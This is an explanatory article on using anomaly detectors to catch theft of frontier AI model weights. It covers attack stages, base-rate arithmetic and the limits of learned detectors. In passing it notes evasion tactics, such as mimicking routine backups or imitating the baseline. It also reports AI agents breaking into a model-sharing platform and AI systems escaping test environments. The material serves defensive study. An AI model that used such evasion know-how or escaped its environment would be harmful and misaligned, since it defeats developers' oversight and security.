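# Machine-learning anomaly detection against the theft of AI model weights

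## What stealing weights involves and how an anomaly detector works

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever holds a copy can run the model. Most companies that build frontier models, the most capable ones, keep the weights secret and sell access to the model's answers. They protect the weights with some tools that block access and others that detect theft. One of the detection tools is the anomaly detector, software that learns a profile of normal activity on a network, a storage system or an account and flags departures from it. Companies hope that exfiltration, which means moving stolen data out of the owner's control, will look unlike anything their staff and machines do on an ordinary day when the stolen file is very large.

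### The file and where its copies sit

A model's weights are the numbers produced by training, which is expensive. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how to secure weights, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a copy at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief also needs the model's architecture, the layout the weights fit into, but might infer it from the structure of the weights. The thief can then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

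The size of the file depends on how many weights there are and how many bytes each one takes. A trillion weights fill 2 terabytes at two bytes each, or 1 terabyte at one byte each, a format often used to save space. Developers of closed models rarely publish the number of weights. RAND wrote in 2024 that frontier models were reaching terabytes and would grow substantially, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) refers to "multi-terabyte model weights". RAND's researchers thought this size helped defenders because it should make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent, and much of the case for anomaly detection depends on that assumption.

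Copies of a model's weights exist in many places. During training, a cluster saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights, and storage systems keep them along with the finished version. Each group of inference servers, the machines that answer users, loads a full copy into memory. Researchers open copies with their own tools to test or adjust the model. In February 2026 Anthropic served Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it had separate government versions in Amazon's clouds for secret and top-secret work. Customers expect a commercial model to be online at all hours, and RAND pointed out that this limits how far a developer can isolate it. But most people and programs that use the weights don't need unrestricted read access to them, so a developer can provide a narrow interface that runs the model without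 handing over the file.

### From entry to finished copy

In a theft over the network, the intruder first gets in by stealing an employee's login, taking over a laptop or planting code in software that the company installs. The intruder then collects more credentials and moves between machines until reaching one that has permission to read the weights. The next step is staging, which means copying the files to a place from which data can leave, often compressing, encrypting or splitting them on the way. Egress, the transfer of the data out of the network, may take hours. At one gigabit per second, 2 terabytes take about four and a half hours. The theft is complete once the last piece the thief needs reaches a machine outside the owner's control. An insider with access to the weights can skip the early stages, and someone who carries the weights out on a disk doesn't need to send them over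 the network.

The controls Anthropic listed in February follow roughly the same route. Hardware security keys and a list of approved software protect the point of entry. A second employee must approve requests for access to the weights, and privileged cloud logins expire every hour. Storage rules block anyone from writing weights outside the company's perimeter, and limits on outgoing bandwidth slow large transfers. Centralised logging with automated anomaly detection, one of the ten controls listed, covers the whole infrastructure. Anthropic designed the programme to stop most non-state attackers. It explicitly left out states with novel attack methods and "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights.

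Many people in the field describe the strength of such defences with RAND's five security levels. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed the routes by which an attacker could reach the weights, and estimated which kinds of attacker could manage each route. Each level is a set of measures matched to a kind of attacker. SL1 is meant to stop amateurs, SL2 professionals who attack opportunistically, SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 standard operations by the world's leading cyber powers, and SL5 those powers' top-priority operations. Judging by what Anthropic says its February programme excludes, the programme fell short of SL4, and the gap in its coverage of insiders leaves even SL3 in doubt. The levels also matter for judging detectors, because success against criminals is weak evidence of success against an opponent who has the resources to study the detector first.

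### Copying a model and imitating it

Distillation is different from stealing weights, though news reports often call it theft too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines it as training a second model on the outputs of a first to replicate the first model's knowledge and abilities. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions.

The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model. The most detailed official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory that the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued on 8 September. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and alleged that these firms had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government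 awareness". A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on the country's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The campaigns the agencies described gained access through ordinary programming interfaces, cloud resellers, shared subscriptions and a grey market of proxies, rather than by breaking in.

Distilling a model leaves very different traces from stealing its weights. At RAND's rate of four tokens to three words, a billion tokens of English is about 750 million words, or 4 to 5 gigabytes of text. Even ten billion tokens would be only about 2 per cent of the size of a 2-terabyte weight file, and they would leave as ordinary model output, spread over many accounts. A detector that counts outgoing bytes is therefore the wrong tool for catching distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI advised developers to look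 at accounts instead, for instance new ones that run at maximum usage straight away. A thief who copies the weights also gets the model itself, while distillation, according to the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, lets foreign firms release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, as quoted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

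### What is publicly known about weight theft

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of a closed frontier model's weights, but there have been leaks. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta had given its LLaMA model to approved researchers when the weights appeared online in March 2023, and in January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. Both leaks apparently started from copies the developers had already handed out, so they provide little evidence about whether a detector on the developer's own network would have raised an alarm.

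The nearest thing to a network theft may be two breaches at Fireworks AI, a company that runs and trains models for its customers. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported that criminals first took account data and credentials in a breach discovered on 6 October. On 23 October attackers hit an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and a day later they went through the provider to reach those machines and run their own job. Greig listed datasets and "other AI-related data" among the affected material. Two other reports on the company's updated notice, Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*, and 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, also listed model weights. According to 杨, these were unfinished weights belonging to a small number of customers, and Fireworks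 detected the second intrusion on the day it happened. The gang aimed to steal and resell access to models, so the weights seem to have been a by-product.

Other incidents in 2026 sound like weight theft but involved something else. In April, Fortune (2026) covered a report that a group was using Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview without permission through a vendor's environment, but it did not mention a copied file. A packaging error at Anthropic exposed 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes AI agents that broke into a model-sharing platform in July and reached internal datasets and credentials.

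The short list may be incomplete. In an article on AI systems that had escaped their test environments, KQED, a Californian broadcaster, noted that no rule requires developers to disclose such events publicly, and that silence from the other companies doesn't mean nothing happened there. The same caution seems right for the theft of weights, and a developer might never notice the theft at all.

### Signatures and anomalies

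The older way to catch intruders is signature detection, which flags activity that matches a description of a known attack, such as a malicious file with a known fingerprint or a connection to an address that criminals have used before. It identifies known attacks precisely but misses methods that nobody has documented. It is poorly suited to weight theft because there are hardly any past cases from which to write signatures, and an intruder with valid credentials can copy a checkpoint with the same commands that engineers use every day.

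The computer scientist Dorothy Denning set out the alternative in 1987 in *An Intrusion-Detection Model*. Denning hypothesised that exploiting a system's weaknesses involves using it abnormally, so a record of normal use should be enough to reveal the exploitation. In the model, the computer logs who did what to which object and when. It uses the log to build a statistical profile of each user's behaviour, and reports activity that departs from the profile. In one example, similar to weight theft, a user who leaks sensitive documents might log in at unusual times or send data to a remote printer they don't normally use.

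### One simple detector, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to monitor a single service account that reads from the system that stores the model weights. All figures in this example are invented.

The engineers first choose features, the measurements that will represent each day of the account's activity. This example uses three: gigabytes sent out, the number of destinations the account has never contacted before, and the share of traffic sent between midnight and 6 a.m. The detector will miss any theft that leaves all three unchanged, however good its mathematics is.

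Next the detector learns a baseline, the profile of normal activity, from two months of logs. For each feature it computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, a measure of how much the values usually vary. Suppose that, on average, the account sends 40 gigabytes a day with a standard deviation of 10, contacts 2 new destinations with a deviation of 1, and sends 10 per cent of its traffic at night with a deviation of 5 points. If a thief was already active during those two months, the baseline includes the theft. A single enormous backup also distorts the baseline, because it inflates σ and makes later large transfers look ordinary.

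A new day arrives with 65 gigabytes, 4 new destinations and 20 per cent of the traffic at night. For each feature the detector computes z = (x − μ)/σ, the distance from the mean in standard deviations, which gives 2.5, 2 and 2. It then combines them into one score, S = √(z₁² + z₂² + z₃²), about 3.8 in this case. None of the three values is remarkable alone, but together they are fairly unusual. (This formula treats the features as unrelated. If busy days always bring new destinations as well, a better version, the Mahalanobis distance, corrects for the overlap.)

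A score of 3.8 raises an alarm only if it exceeds the threshold. To set it, the engineers score 1,000 benign days and 20 days on which colleagues staged a theft, then count how many of each exceed various thresholds.

| Threshold on S | Theft days flagged (of 20) | Detection rate | Benign days flagged (of 1,000) | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19 | 95% | 40 | 4% |
| 4 | 16 | 80% | 12 | 1.2% |
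| 5 | 12 | 60% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 6 | 7 | 35% | 2 | 0.2% |

The detection rate is the share of real attacks that raise an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of benign events that do. Lowering the threshold from 5 to 3 catches seven more of the staged thefts but multiplies the false alarms by eight, from two or three a day to 20 across 500 such accounts. Moving the threshold improves one rate but worsens the other. To improve both, the engineers need better features or a better model of normal behavior. Precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, depends on both rates and on how rare attacks are.

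The false alarm rate is hard to predict from theory. For a single feature with the threshold at four standard deviations from the mean, Denning cited Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution and guarantees that at most one value in 16 falls beyond the threshold. If the values follow a bell curve, the true figure is about one in 16,000. Network traffic seldom follows a bell curve, so engineers have to measure the rate on their own data.

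### The learned families

Machine-learning detectors replace the mean and standard deviation with a more detailed model of normal activity. They still score each event and compare the score with a threshold to decide whether to flag it. The main types can all train on ordinary logs without examples of attacks, which is a considerable advantage because nobody has a collection of weight thefts.

Clustering methods group similar past events and score a new event by its distance from the nearest group. They suit an account with two kinds of normal day, such as light weekday traffic and a heavy weekend backup, because a single average would describe neither. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and scores an event by how few splits it takes to separate that event from the rest, because outliers take fewer. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each event into a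 few numbers and then rebuilds the event from them. Because it is trained only on normal events, it rebuilds strange ones poorly, and the size of the error is the score.

The other two families score relations between events. A sequence model predicts each action from the ones before it and gives improbable actions a high score. A login, a change of permissions and a bulk read may each be common but rarely occur in that order within ten minutes. A graph model treats accounts, machines and files as points, and each access as a link between two of them. It scores each link by how unlikely it is given all the others, so a billing team account opening a checkpoint store for the first time would get a high score. Both kinds of model can raise an alarm while the intruder is still moving towards the weights, whereas a detector that measures only outgoing volume can't do so until data starts to leave.

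## What an alarm proves when attacks are rare

With its threshold at 5, the detector in the worked example flagged 12 theft days and 5 benign ones, so 12 of its 17 alarms were real, a precision of 71 per cent. The engineers had staged thefts on 20 of the 1,020 test days, whereas on a live network theft might touch one account-day in 100,000. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, the detector would then raise about 830 false alarms for every real one.

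### Bayes' theorem applied to alarms

An event is whatever the detector scores, here one account's activity over one day. Let I mean that an event is part of an attack, and A that it raised an alarm. The sign ¬ means "not" and the vertical bar means "given".

- P(I) is the base rate, the share of all events that belong to attacks.
- P(A|I) is the detection rate.
- P(A|¬I) is the false alarm rate.
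- P(I|A) is the precision.

Tests on staged attacks measure the detection rate and the false alarm rate. An analyst looking at an alarm wants the precision, and Bayes' theorem connects them. The probability that an event is an attack and also raises an alarm equals P(A) × P(I|A). It also equals P(I) × P(A|I). Setting the two products equal and dividing by P(A) gives P(I|A) = P(I) × P(A|I) / P(A). Since alarms come from both attacks and benign events, P(A) is the sum of the two contributions:

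P(I|A) = P(I) × P(A|I) / [P(I) × P(A|I) + P(¬I) × P(A|¬I)]

The theorem is easier to use with odds. The odds of an attack after an alarm are the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of the detection rate to the false alarm rate. At threshold 5 that ratio is 60 per cent to 0.5 per cent, or 120, so an alarm raises odds of 1 to 100,000 to about 1 to 830. Theft is still very unlikely at those odds. Ignoring the starting odds is known as the base-rate fallacy.

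Precision alone is a poor target when choosing a threshold. Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006) point out in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* that precision is highest when the false alarm rate falls to zero, even if the detection rate also falls to zero.

### Axelsson's argument

The standard statement of the problem for computer security is Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), expanded the next year as *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Axelsson assumes a small site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. The site logs a million audit records a day, each describing one action on a computer. There are one or two attempted intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in about ten records. With two intrusions, 20 records in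 a million are intrusive, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Axelsson then treats every ten records as one event, giving 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusive.

If a detector checks 100,000 events a day and two of them are intrusions, a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 means about one false alarm a day. If the detector catches both intrusions, two alarms in three are real. If it catches 70 per cent of intrusions, precision (the share of alarms that are real) falls only to 58 per cent. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, there are about 100 false alarms a day, and precision is about 2 per cent even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits what a detector can do, and that it has to be around 1 in 100,000 per event or lower.

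That figure depends partly on Axelsson's judgement that a site's one security officer would soon ignore a detector that was wrong half the time. Axelsson based this on studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills, because nobody had run the experiment in computer security. Axelsson also called the probabilities subjective. The assumed one or two attempts a day looks far too high for weight theft. The assumed ten records per intrusion may be too low, though, and Axelsson conceded that someone using a stolen account could leave many more.

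### An AI developer with 10,000 machines

The figures in this example are invented. A developer has 10,000 machines and scores each one once a day, which makes 3.65 million machine-days in a year. One theft that year touches 5 machines for 30 days, or 150 machine-days, so the base rate is about 1 in 24,000. The detector catches 90 per cent of those 150 machine-days, which gives 135 true alarms.

| False alarm rate | False alarms in the year | False alarms per day | Precision |
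|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36,500 | 100 | 0.37% |
| 0.1% | 3,650 | 10 | 3.6% |
| 0.01% | 365 | 1 | 27% |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 37 | 0.1 | 79% |

In a year with a theft, a 1 per cent false alarm rate here means 135 true alarms among 36,500 false ones. At Axelsson's rate of 1 in 100,000, most alarms are real and the team sees a false one about every ten days. In a year without a theft, every alarm is false, so precision is zero however good the detector is.

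Accuracy, the share of all events classified correctly, is not a useful measure here, because software that never raised an alarm would be 99.996 per cent accurate on these machines. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, rejects accuracy because it gives a correctly ignored benign event the same weight as a detected attack. Erbacher also found that researchers use "false alarm rate" to mean the share of benign events flagged, the share of alarms that are false, or even the share of attacks missed. For the detector in the table's top row, those would be 1 per cent, 99.6 per cent and 10 per cent.

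### What counts as one event

All these numbers depend on the unit that the detector scores. Networks carry data in small pieces called packets, and a flow is the set of packets that make up one connection. Suppose that each of the 10,000 machines makes 10,000 flows a day, that ten flows on each affected machine-day carry stolen data, and that the theft falls within one calendar month. With detection held at 90 per cent and false alarms at 1 per cent, the same theft looks like this:

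| Unit scored | Units in the year | Units touched by the theft | False alarms in the year | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flow | 36.5 billion | 1,500 | 365 million | 0.0004% |
| One machine for a day | 3.65 million | 150 | 36,500 | 0.37% |
| One machine for a month | 120,000 | 5 | 1,200 | 0.37% |
| All machines for a month | 12 | 1 | 0.1 | 89% |

Scoring each machine monthly instead of daily cuts the number of false alarms by a factor of 30 but doesn't change precision. If the whole fleet is scored monthly, an alarm shows only that something odd happened somewhere on 10,000 machines in the past month. Fleet-wide scoring appears to solve the problem if the detection and false alarm rates are held constant, but that's unrealistic because the traffic of five machines would probably disappear in the fleet's monthly total. A false alarm rate measured on one unit therefore can't be applied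 to another.

Scoring the smallest units, individual packets, can produce a very large number of false alarms. In Erbacher's example, an organisation that received 2.5 terabytes a day, a volume reported in 2011, would handle about 120 million packets an hour. At a false-alarm rate of 0.37 per cent, which Erbacher considers close to the best published results, it would get about 442,000 false alarms an hour. This is close to a worst case because it counts every flagged packet as a separate alarm. Erbacher notes that scoring whole sessions causes less trouble and that software might remove duplicates.

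Axelsson described a related difficulty, the unit of analysis problem, which is deciding how much data a detector must examine before we can say it has missed an intrusion. In a theft that lasts a month, a miss on one machine-day hardly matters if the detector flags the next. Collins's *Payoff Based IDS Evaluation* includes this in a model of exfiltration, where the thief must move a file of fixed size over a series of rounds and gains nothing if detected in any round. If D is the chance of detection per round, the thief goes undetected for k rounds with probability (1 − D)^k.

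With 150 machine-days of attack activity in a year, a detection rate of just 2 per cent would give a 95 per cent chance of at least one true alarm, so the developer could set a very strict threshold. At that detection rate and 1 false alarm per 100,000 machine-days, there would be about three true alarms and 37 false ones in the year. Precision would be under 8 per cent, but a team could investigate all 40 alarms thoroughly.

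The weakest assumption is that each machine-day gives the detector an independent chance to catch the theft. A thief whose copying looks like a routine backup on the first day will probably look like one on the thirtieth. If the detector's features don't capture the theft at all, it will miss the theft on all 150 machine-days. The real chance of at least one alarm is between 2 and 95 per cent, and the alarm may come after the thief has taken most of the file.

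### Ranking alarms and combining signals

A security team can rank events by how suspicious they are and investigate only the top few. Ho, Sharma and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings*, searching 370 million emails from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory for messages that trick a chosen employee into giving up a password. The laboratory knew of fewer than ten successful attacks in almost four years of mail, while a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would have meant 370,000 false alarms. Their method scores each event by counting how many others look at least as benign in every respect, so an event ranks high only if it is suspicious in several ways.

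The detector produced fewer than ten alerts a day. It found six of the seven known successful attacks, nine failed ones, and two successful ones that nobody had noticed. Standard anomaly detectors given the same features needed at least nine times as many alerts to find as many attacks. The great majority of the alerts must still have been false, but an analyst could check a month of them in 15 minutes. This is good evidence that low precision can be tolerable when each alarm is quick to check. It is less clear whether an analyst could dismiss an odd transfer from a checkpoint store in a few seconds. Ranking also limits the number of alarms without making any of them more likely to be real, and a team that reads ten alarms a day will miss a theft that ranks eleventh.

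Combining signals raises precision. Suppose two detectors each have a 90 per cent detection rate and a 1 per cent false alarm rate, and the team responds only when both raise an alarm. *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) gives the rule for independent detectors, which is to multiply their rates. Detection falls to 81 per cent and false alarms to 0.01 per cent, and precision on the 10,000 machines rises from 0.37 per cent to 25 per cent. Independence is hard to achieve, though. When engineers move a set of checkpoints to a new storage provider, a detector of large transfers and a detector of new destinations will both raise false alarms.

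*Hopper* (2021) tests combined evidence more realistically. The system links logins into paths across a company's machines and looks for signs that an intruder has switched to someone else's credentials. On 15 months of data from Dropbox, it detected 94.5 per cent of attacks with about nine false alarms a day, an eighth as many as the best earlier method. But 326 of the attacks were simulations its developers added to the data, and one was an exercise by Dropbox's own testers. The data contained no known real attack, so the system raised about 4,000 false alarms over the 15 months without catching a confirmed intruder.

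### Weighing a missed theft against a false alarm

Low precision matters less when a miss is far more harmful than a false alarm. If a miss is C times as harmful, responding to an alarm is worthwhile whenever its chance of being real exceeds 1/(1 + C). Ulvila and Gaffney analysed a detector with five settings and C = 500, where the break-even precision is 0.2 per cent. Responding to its alarms was worthwhile at any base rate from about 7 in 100 million to 7 in 1,000. Below that range it was best to ignore the detector, and above it to treat every event as an intrusion. Within the range, the best setting became more sensitive as attacks became more common.

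For model weights, C could be enormous. If the loss is the reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4, and checking an alarm takes an analyst one hour at $100, the developer with 10,000 machines spends about $3.7 million a year on alarms at a 1 per cent false alarm rate. If the checks reliably stop theft, that spending is worthwhile as long as a theft is attempted at least once every 21 years or so. At 1 false alarm in 100,000, the developer spends under $4,000 a year, which is worthwhile even if attempts are thousands of years apart. Training cost is only a rough stand-in for the loss, since the developer keeps its own copy and the harm from misuse could be much larger. The calculation also assumes that analysts check the hundredth alarm of the day as carefully as the first.

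The cost of a false alarm also depends on the response. If cutting a cluster off from the network costs $1 million in lost service, C drops to 78 and the break-even precision rises to 1.3 per cent. An alarm with a 0.37 per cent chance of being real would justify an hour's investigation but not an automatic shutdown.

### Waiting for a second alarm

A team can also wait for more evidence. In the 10,000-machine example, each alarm multiplies the odds of theft by 90. One alarm on a machine gives a probability of 0.37 per cent, a second the next day raises it to 25 per cent, and a third raises it to 97 per cent. This again assumes that alarms on successive days are independent, but a new backup job that sets off the detector on Monday will probably set it off again on Tuesday.

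*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* derives the best time to wait before acting on an alarm, as well as a "myopic" policy that is easier to put into practice. In simulations, the myopic policy did better than rules that organisations often use, including acting after a fixed number of alarms. Adjusting the detector may help more. *The Configuration and Waiting Time Policies for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) found that changing the detector's settings cut costs significantly compared with waiting under fixed settings. Both results come from models rather than from working security teams.

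Waiting for the next day's alarm makes sense only if little is lost in the meantime. It could work against a thief who spreads the copying over weeks, but it would be useless against one who can copy the whole file in a few hours.

### Nobody knows the base rate

The 150 machine-days of theft in the example are a guess. No thefts have been publicly confirmed, but that count would omit any that detectors missed, and even a true count of zero would leave the rate uncertain. If five developers had each guarded such a model for four years without a theft, that record would still be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with one theft per developer every seven years. With 90 per cent detection and 1 false alarm in 100,000, long-run precision would be about 35 per cent if a theft like the one in the example happened every seven years, and under 4 per cent if it happened once a century.

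Staged attacks can't show how often real ones occur, because engineers decide how many to stage. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision but warns that it is misleading when the test data contain too many attacks. It also advises researchers to discuss false alarms relative to the volume of benign events, which shows how much work the alarms would create. A developer can measure this false-alarm rate on its own network without knowing how often thieves attack.

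Intruders partly control the base rate. Cárdenas and colleagues note that intruders choose how often to attack, can invent methods that lower the detection rate, and can send harmless traffic designed to set off alarms. They suggest plotting the detection rate against precision for a range of base rates and choosing the detector that does best against the worst intruder within that range.

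## The argument that intrusion detection is an open-world task

The alarm calculations take a detection rate and a false alarm rate as given, but a learned detector may not achieve good values of either. *Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) gives the best-known explanation. Machine learning had succeeded at recognising printed text, translating documents and filtering spam, and researchers had built dozens of learned intrusion detectors. Yet Sommer and Paxson found hardly any in real use. Sites instead ran Snort, which matches traffic against signatures.

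Sommer and Paxson's title refers to the closed-world assumption. A system that relies on it has examples of one class and assigns everything else to the other. An anomaly detector does this when it learns normal traffic and treats the rest as suspect. Sommer and Paxson accepted that this can work if the model of normal activity is very precise or if mistakes do little harm, but they thought neither was true of networks. Intrusion detection is an open-world task, meaning that the system receives kinds of input that were not in its training data, and many of these are harmless.

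Four years earlier, Gates and Taylor (2006) had questioned the same foundations in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*. Denning's hypothesis that attacks look abnormal concerned the users of a single computer, and Gates and Taylor objected that researchers had applied it to whole networks almost unchanged. They doubted nine of the field's assumptions, including that anomalous activity is malicious, that clean training data exist and that administrators have time to interpret alarms. Sommer and Paxson's paper won a Test of Time award in 2020. In the announcement by Corelight (2020), a network monitoring company both men co-founded, Sommer said the challenges "remain largely the same today". Sommer and Paxson's argument has six premises.

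### Learning finds resemblances better than novelties

Stanford lecture slides that teach this argument contrast intrusion detection with product recommendation. An online shop can learn which items customers tend to buy together from millions of purchases. A classifier has many examples of each class and only has to tell the classes apart, whereas an anomaly detector has examples of almost nothing except normal activity, so it needs a perfect model of what is normal. The slides conclude that machine learning is better suited to finding variants of known attacks than to finding new ones.

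But learned detectors do sometimes catch attacks that were absent from their training data. *IDSForge* (2026) describes a detector that trained on one day of benign traffic and then faced attacks from the whole week. Its F1 score, which combines detection rate and precision, was 97.55 per cent. Two rival systems that learned from labelled attacks scored 79 and 63 per cent after the second day. The traffic came from CIC-IDS2017, an artificial benchmark with known flaws, so this is weak evidence about a live network. Signature tools' dependence on existing rules is a worse problem, as *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026) points out after replaying the traffic of a 2011 botnet past one of them. (The paper credits Sommer and Paxson with the view that learned detectors escape this problem, which is nearly the opposite of their argument.)

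How well a detector can find new attacks depends on how different they look from benign traffic. *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection* (Rimmer, Nadeem and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis which found that malicious traffic is more of an outlier than benign traffic on average, but that the two overlap strongly. If a thief copies a checkpoint with an engineer's usual commands, the resulting traffic may well fall in the overlap.

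### Mistakes cost more than in other uses

In intrusion detection both kinds of error are serious, because a miss can lead to any amount of damage and every false alarm takes up an analyst's time. By comparison, a poor product recommendation may lose a shop one sale, and a spam filter does little harm when it lets junk through, though it does more when it discards an important message. Errors in intrusion detection are also harder to correct, since working out whether an odd connection was an intrusion takes much more effort than proofreading a clumsy machine translation.

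One could reply that many false alarms are justified if missing an attack would do enough harm. This is easiest to accept when each false alarm is as quick to check as the Berkeley laboratory's deceptive emails were.

Gates and Taylor thought researchers were far too tolerant of false alarms. They cited a system that detected 99.9 per cent of attacks with a 14 per cent false alarm rate, and noted that it was unclear whether the 14 per cent referred to packets, sessions or something else. By 2022 more researchers were working on the problem, for instance by adding context to alarms or pairing an anomaly detector with a signature tool. Rimmer and colleagues still found too little work on why false alarms arise. They also noted reports that companies were increasingly using detectors with manageable error rates, often built for specific scenarios. Vendors rarely publish how these detectors work,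 so outsiders can't compare them.

### An anomaly is not yet an attack

If an account fails to log in 10,000 times, someone may be guessing the password, or its owner may have changed the password and forgotten to update a script. The detector's output is the same in both cases. Sommer and Paxson used the term "semantic gap" for the difference between finding a statistical anomaly and knowing what it means. An alarm such as "HTTP traffic of host did not match profile", an example from the Stanford slides, leaves nearly all the interpretation to the analyst.

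Gates and Taylor collected evidence that anomalies often have harmless explanations. A 1990 study of a computer science department's network traced its anomalies to a flood of broadcast messages, a malfunctioning machine, a new protocol and a graduate student's project, none of which was an attack. A 2005 study identified eight types of anomaly in network traffic, and Gates and Taylor considered only four of them potentially malicious. They classed the other four, including very large transfers between two points, as unusual but legitimate. This is a problem for anyone guarding model weights, because a quick theft would also look like a very large transfer between two points.

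A clear policy can narrow the gap. If a site bans peer-to-peer file sharing, an alarm about file sharing indicates a violation, whatever the motive. A university might regard the same traffic as normal. Software can also help analysts find the cause of an alarm. *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool called OWAD that picks out the log entries most responsible for a change in a system's behaviour. For one device on a Chinese power grid, it selected about 200 entries, which an operator labelled and explained in half an hour. Even so, Rimmer and colleagues wrote in 2022 that an anomaly is most probably a false alert.

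### Benign traffic varies at every time scale

Sommer and Paxson illustrated this premise with measurements of an office-style network from August 1989. The plots show packet counts over intervals of 100, 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 seconds. The traffic looks similarly bursty in all five, a property mathematicians call self-similarity.

If the counts in successive intervals were independent, averaging over m intervals would shrink their variance in proportion to 1/m. In self-similar traffic, the variance shrinks only as 1/m^β, where β lies between 0 and 1. With β at 0.4, a value chosen for illustration, averaging over 100 intervals cuts the standard deviation by a factor of 2.5, compared with 10 for independent counts. Lengthening the measurement window therefore steadies the baseline much less than engineers might expect, and coarser measurements let a thief hide more within them. Separate baselines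 for each hour of the day and day of the week help with regular cycles.

Traffic also changes permanently, which makes a detector's training data out of date. This change in the data over time is called concept drift. Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues (2022), in *AnoShift*, measured its effect using ten years of traffic from Kyoto University. They trained detectors on data from 2006 to 2010 and tested them on later years. Performance fell as the gap grew, and on traffic from 2014 and 2015 all the detectors did worse than random guessing. Han and colleagues' analysis of the same data shows one reason. Connections using UDP, one of the internet's basic protocols, made up about 1 per cent of the traffic until 2010 and more than 85 per cent in 2014 and 2015. The traffic came from honeypots, decoy machines that attract attackers, and almost 90 per cent of it was malicious, so the decline may not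 be the same size on an ordinary network.

The usual response to drift is to retrain the detector. New but harmless activity and real attacks both depart from the old baseline, so somebody has to check the new data before the detector learns from it.

Researchers were still working on the problem of changing traffic in 2026. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) reports that a large enterprise's benign traffic shifted significantly within a few months and that new attack patterns appeared. *IDSMorph* (2026) starts from the observation that changes in clients, services and requests move legitimate traffic away from the baseline and cause false alarms.

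### Sound test data are scarce

Developers of translation software could use multilingual European Union documents. Intrusion detection has no comparable public resource, because real traffic contains private messages and business secrets. Removing these may also remove features needed for detection.

Real traffic is also full of attacks. Gates and Taylor cite one arbitrarily chosen day on which 138 outside machines each scanned at least 25,000 addresses at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Together, the machines made about 8 million connection attempts, more than twice the number of incoming connections that succeeded. A detector trained on such a day will learn that scanning is normal.

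A company can measure false alarms on its own network without public data, but a detection rate from staged attacks covers only the attacks its staff thought of. Outsiders can't check either number. Rimmer and colleagues doubted anyone could produce a perfectly cleaned set of real traffic, and saw more promise in shared collections that researchers label and update together. Four years later, *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a review of the field, still described the shortage of varied, well-documented public data as a fundamental constraint on evaluation.

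### Attackers adapt

Unlike shoppers using a recommendation system, intruders have a strong reason to mislead a detector. Gates and Taylor describe an experiment in which researchers found the blind spots of a detector that monitored a single computer, then altered an attack until it fell within them. The researchers expected the same method to work against network detectors.

By contrast, Han and colleagues point out that a detector trained only on normal data has no model of attacks to go out of date, so a new attack method doesn't degrade it as it would a signature tool. This helps against attackers who change their methods for reasons unrelated to the detector, but not against an attacker who studies the baseline and imitates it.

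How much this matters depends on who is attacking. The Stanford slides advise defenders to ask whether they face targeted attacks or only the indiscriminate scanning that reaches every network. If they face only scanning, they can largely ignore evasion. A company that holds the weights of a frontier model can't ignore it, because the company has to plan for the state attackers in RAND's top two security levels.

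Having to copy data out limits how far an intruder can adapt. Rimmer and colleagues note that skilled intruders may enter by unknown methods, infect only a few machines and rarely contact their controllers, but the exfiltration may still be easy to see in outgoing traffic. An intruder can change the timing, route and appearance of a transfer more easily than the amount of data in it.

### Sommer and Paxson's remedy

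Sommer and Paxson wanted people to keep using machine learning, but differently. They advised deciding which attacks matter in a particular environment, keeping the detector's task narrow, and understanding what it can detect and why.

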